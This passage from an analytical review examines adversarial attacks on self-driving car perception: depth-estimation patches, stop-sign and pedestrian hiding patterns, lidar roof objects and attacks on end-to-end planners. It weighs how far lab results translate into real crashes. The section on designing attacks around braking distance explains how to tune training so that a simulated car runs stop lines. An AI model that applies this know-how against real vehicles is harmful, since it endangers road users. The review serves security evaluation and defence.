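The last column is for a car that brakes according to the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. The true value at 20 m is 1.2 seconds. If the car calculates its closing speed from the same false distances, a 30 per cent error scales the distance and the speed equally and cancels out. With the fixed disparity error, the estimated distance falls faster than the true one, so the obstacle seems to approach at 28 m/s and the car would brake too early.

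The measured error from Cheng and colleagues' 2022 patch grew as the car got closer, which is more dangerous than any of the patterns above. In their digital tests, it reached 16.84 m at a true distance of 7 m, so the obstacle appeared to be almost 24 m away. A car following the rule in the table would not have started braking yet, and full braking from that point would only slow it to 48 km/h before impact.

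The distance at which researchers test an attack also determines the speeds at which the result matters most. Zhao and colleagues photographed their patches at 7 m, the stopping distance at 36 km/h. The 3D2Fool texture weakened beyond about 9 m, the stopping distance at 40 km/h. A faster car should already be braking at those distances, so the attack would have to make it release the brakes.

### From missed frames to a missed object

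How many missed frames a tracker can bridge depends on its settings. A tracker typically starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report that Apollo deletes a track after 6 misses, Autoware.AI after 5, and a tracker from a research paper after 40. At 20 frames a second, 40 misses last two seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 33 m.

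The success rate in single frames is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. If frames were independent, an attack that hides an object in half of them would hide it in all six frames of a given sequence only 1.6 per cent of the time. An attack with a 98 per cent success rate would do so 89 per cent of the time. Real misses tend to cluster, so long runs of them are more common than this calculation suggests.

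Wang and colleagues tested how attacks affect the whole car, but they attacked stop sign detection instead of depth estimation. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often four camera detectors found each sign in nine distance bands. A driving simulator then dropped detections at random to match those rates, while a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car at 25 to 35 mph.

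No published attack made the car run past the stop line at any speed where it stopped for a normal sign. The researchers contrast this with the attacks' success in single frames, which averaged about 45 per cent. But their detection rates for the normal sign show that much of this success had nothing to do with the attacks:

| Detector and attack | Normal sign missed | Altered sign missed | Car passed the stop line |
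|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The miss rates are averages over the nine distance bands, so the attack's 71 per cent includes distances beyond 20 m, where YOLO v2 never found even the normal sign. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one. The experiment shows that these attacks, as the researchers reproduced them, had little effect at the distances that determine whether a car stops. It is therefore weak evidence that a car can withstand an attack that actually hides an object in most frames.

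At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to stop. YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90 per cent of frames when the car was 15 to 20 m away, so the tracker had the sign in memory before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time.

### Designing an attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they matched the mix of sign sizes in training to what a camera captures as a car approaches at constant speed. Earlier attackers had trained on all sizes equally often, but a distant sign grows slowly in the image and a near one grows fast, so small sizes fill more frames. The number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 30 pixels should appear four times as often in training as a width of 60. Second, they limited training to distances between the shortest braking distance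 and the distance at which the detector first finds a normal sign.

With both changes, the car ran past the stop line in 72 per cent of runs on average, counting only speeds at which it obeyed the normal sign. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned FTE attack succeeded in every run at 35 mph but in only 10 per cent of runs at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. A slower car can stop in a shorter distance, which gives the detector more time to find the sign at close range.

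The original attack, FTE, also worked when the car's braking was limited. At 35 mph, it caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but with a limit of 3.4 m/s² it succeeded in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's. The lower limit increases the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 m, so the car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the detector is less reliable.

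The paper's claim that earlier attacks don't affect how the car drives applies only to the stop signs. In simulations with a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs with the previously published pattern and 82 per cent with the new one. The paper gives no collision rate for ordinary clothing, so some of the collisions may be due to the detectors' own limits rather than the pattern.

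*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), by contrast, treats close range as the dangerous distance. In its physical test, a pedestrian wore a pattern printed on an A4 sheet while a phone inside a car filmed the approach. The detector missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds over the last 4 m. The car must therefore have averaged less than 2 m/s (7 km/h), a speed from which it could have stopped within about 30 cm. At 60 km/h, a car covers 4 m in about a quarter of a second. Missing the pedestrian at that range therefore matters mainly if the car is creeping forward or would stop braking when the detection vanished.

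In some newer systems, a single network plans the car's path from the sensor data without a separate tracker, and an attacker can target the path directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on four such planners, tested on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark rather than in a real car. Changing the pixels of each frame separately led to a collision rate of 38.4 per cent, but a single fixed patch, which an attacker could print, reached only 13.6 per cent. The patch also raised the share of dangerously short times to collision for one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. In a test on one drive, a random texture left the collision rates unchanged, so the effect came from the optimised pattern.

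### Following an error through the software

In their survey, Qingzhao Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw a graph for each attack. Each node is an error in one part of the car, rated for how precisely the attacker controls it, how continuously it lasts and how close to the car it appears. Each connection gives the conditions required for the error to reach the next part. For example, if an attack works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames, its continuity can be rated medium at most, though tracking can raise it again. A collision or hard braking requires an error close to a moving car.

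In the graph, patches that target depth estimation cause a large, moderately controlled depth error, which leads to a planning error and then to a collision or needless braking. This path has no condition about other sensors, whereas the path for patches that hide an object is limited to camera-only cars. The depth path probably needs a similar condition, because a car that measures distance with lidar might not use the camera's depth at all.

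The survey also explains why a laboratory pipeline can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a network that predicts how other vehicles will move, and treat the result as a self-driving car. Apollo uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and relies on the lane layout elsewhere. It also smooths each object's path and makes no prediction for objects that barely move. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work in the laboratory pipeline and fail in Apollo.

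Later stages can also make an error worse. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues changed the label of the car in front to "motorcycle" for half a second in nuScenes data, leaving its detected position correct. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track, including its record of the car's movement. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car in front had no predicted path. In another test, they shifted the self-driving car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the predictor wrongly expected another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

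The graphs do not include probabilities. Only 53 per cent of the 15 specialists who reviewed them approved of how they represent uncertainty, the lowest rating in the review. The graphs are more useful for identifying what an attack still has to achieve than for estimating how often it would cause a crash.

### How close the tests come to real driving

Most of the evidence comes from tests that leave out part of the chain:

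| Kind of test | Example | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | The AdvMTO cone in nuScenes data | Does the effect survive fabrication and real sensors? |
| Driving simulator | Apollo driving into the MSF-ADV cone | Do the simulated sensor data match real ones? |
| Miniature | 3D2Fool on a 1:24 model car | Does it work at full size, distance and speed? |
| Real object, fixed sensors | Scratched lenses filming an approaching SUV | Does it work from a moving car? |
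| Real drive, analysed afterwards | Cheng and colleagues' patched car | Would the car have braked? |
| Vehicle whose software reacts | Mirrors that made Autoware brake | Would other vehicles respond in the same way? |

No kind of test is better than the others in every respect. A simulator can test the braking decision, which a recorded drive on a real road cannot. A miniature vehicle can have real sensors and working controls, but tests on it may still reveal little about braking at road speed. *RACF* (2026) reports tests on the QCar 2, a small indoor vehicle driven at 1 to 2 m/s. The system detects a stop sign, then takes the median depth within the sign's outline as the distance. A printed patch that hid the sign therefore also removed the distance reading, even though the patch did not target depth. But a vehicle moving at 2 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² stops within 29 cm, so there is very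 little braking distance to misjudge.

Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 15 included real-world tests, and even fewer included them in varied weather and light. Seven studies examined attacks on sensor fusion. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues similarly found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against fused sensors. Khan and colleagues found no study of an attack that degrades perception gradually, for example by slowly corrupting a lidar's calibration.

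They attribute the shortage of road tests mainly to cost and access. A realistic test needs a closed track, a safety driver and a car fitted with instruments, and few academic researchers can examine the fusion software of a commercial vehicle. Simulators can only partly replace road tests, because their developers built them to test driving functions. To simulate lidar spoofing accurately, for example, a simulator has to model the timing and spread of the laser pulses and how the sensor processes them. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform intended to narrow the gap between simulation and road tests by connecting simulated attacks to the controls of a physical vehicle.

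Lidar spoofing, like printed patches, is less effective in fog and heavy rain, as Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues note. But the same weather also degrades the lidar's normal measurements, which might otherwise have exposed an attack on the camera. A test in clear weather can therefore overestimate how well both the attack and the defence would work in bad weather.

Most attackers in these studies also know more than a real attacker would. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* cites a 2021 incident in which a hacker reportedly extracted the inputs and outputs of a Tesla's depth estimation module. If that is right, an attacker could buy the same model of car and test patterns on it without knowing the network's weights. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that patches made for one driving model also worked on another, scoring 100 per cent on one measure of success. Both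 models process images with the same type of network, ResNet-34, so this is an easy test of whether an attack works on unknown software. It is closer to attacking a car after a software update than to attacking another manufacturer's car.

### When an ordinary object does the same damage

A realistic test also needs a control, like the plain grey ball in the earlier rooftop studies. Luo Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, put either a plain ball-shaped object or an optimised version of it on the roofs of cars. The objects were up to about 1.4 m wide. The researchers optimised them on KITTI data and then tested them in the CARLA simulator as well. The table shows how far each object reduced a lidar detector's average precision, as a percentage of its original value:

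| Detector | KITTI, plain | KITTI, optimised | CARLA, plain | CARLA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 35.2 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 46.1 |

On KITTI, optimisation clearly made the object more harmful. In the simulator, the plain ball did about as much damage as the optimised object on three of the four detectors. An experimenter who tested only the optimised object in the simulator would have credited the attack with an effect that any bulky roof load might have. PointPillars, a fifth detector, was more sensitive to optimisation. In a simulated car-following scenario, its average precision was 0.67 without an object, 0.56 with the plain ball and 0.37 with the optimised one. With random noise added to the sensor data, the plain ball reduced it from 0.70 to 0.37.

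Some of these errors may not affect driving. The plain ball reduced Voxel R-CNN's precision on KITTI by 11.2 per cent for full 3D boxes but by only 1.2 per cent when the researchers compared the boxes from above. The detector evidently still placed most of the cars correctly on the road and got the height wrong, perhaps because it included the ball in the box.

Luo Cheng and colleagues also 3D-printed an optimised object and tested it on a small car with a real lidar. They present this as a single small-scale demonstration and leave physical tests out of their standard procedure because these are expensive and hard to repeat. In their main tests they set the reflectivity of every point to zero, so the results cover only the object's shape, whereas real surfaces also differ in how they reflect laser light. The usual limits on size and smoothness do not guarantee that an object can be built.

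### Production cars and public roads

Several experiments used production hardware, including commercial lidars and an Audi's front camera, but the π-Jack study tested the driving consequences in simulation. The BMW in the SwitchPatch test carried the patch and was not the car under attack. When software made a braking decision in these tests, it was usually Apollo or Autoware, which researchers can inspect. A manufacturer's own system may have different trackers, safety margins and emergency braking, so these results don't give a crash rate for any particular model of car.

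Crash statistics do not fill that gap. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that companies reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. They use the figure as evidence that incidents have become more common as more of these vehicles are on the road, and do not attribute any of the crashes to an attack. The total includes crashes caused by ordinary driving errors, other drivers' mistakes and accidental sensor failures.

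Even in a detailed investigation, it could be hard to tell an attack from an accident. The plain ball on the roof caused detection errors without adversarial design, and a large roof box might do the same on a family car. A printed patch would probably still be on the van after a crash, but a laser would leave no trace outside the car's sensor logs.
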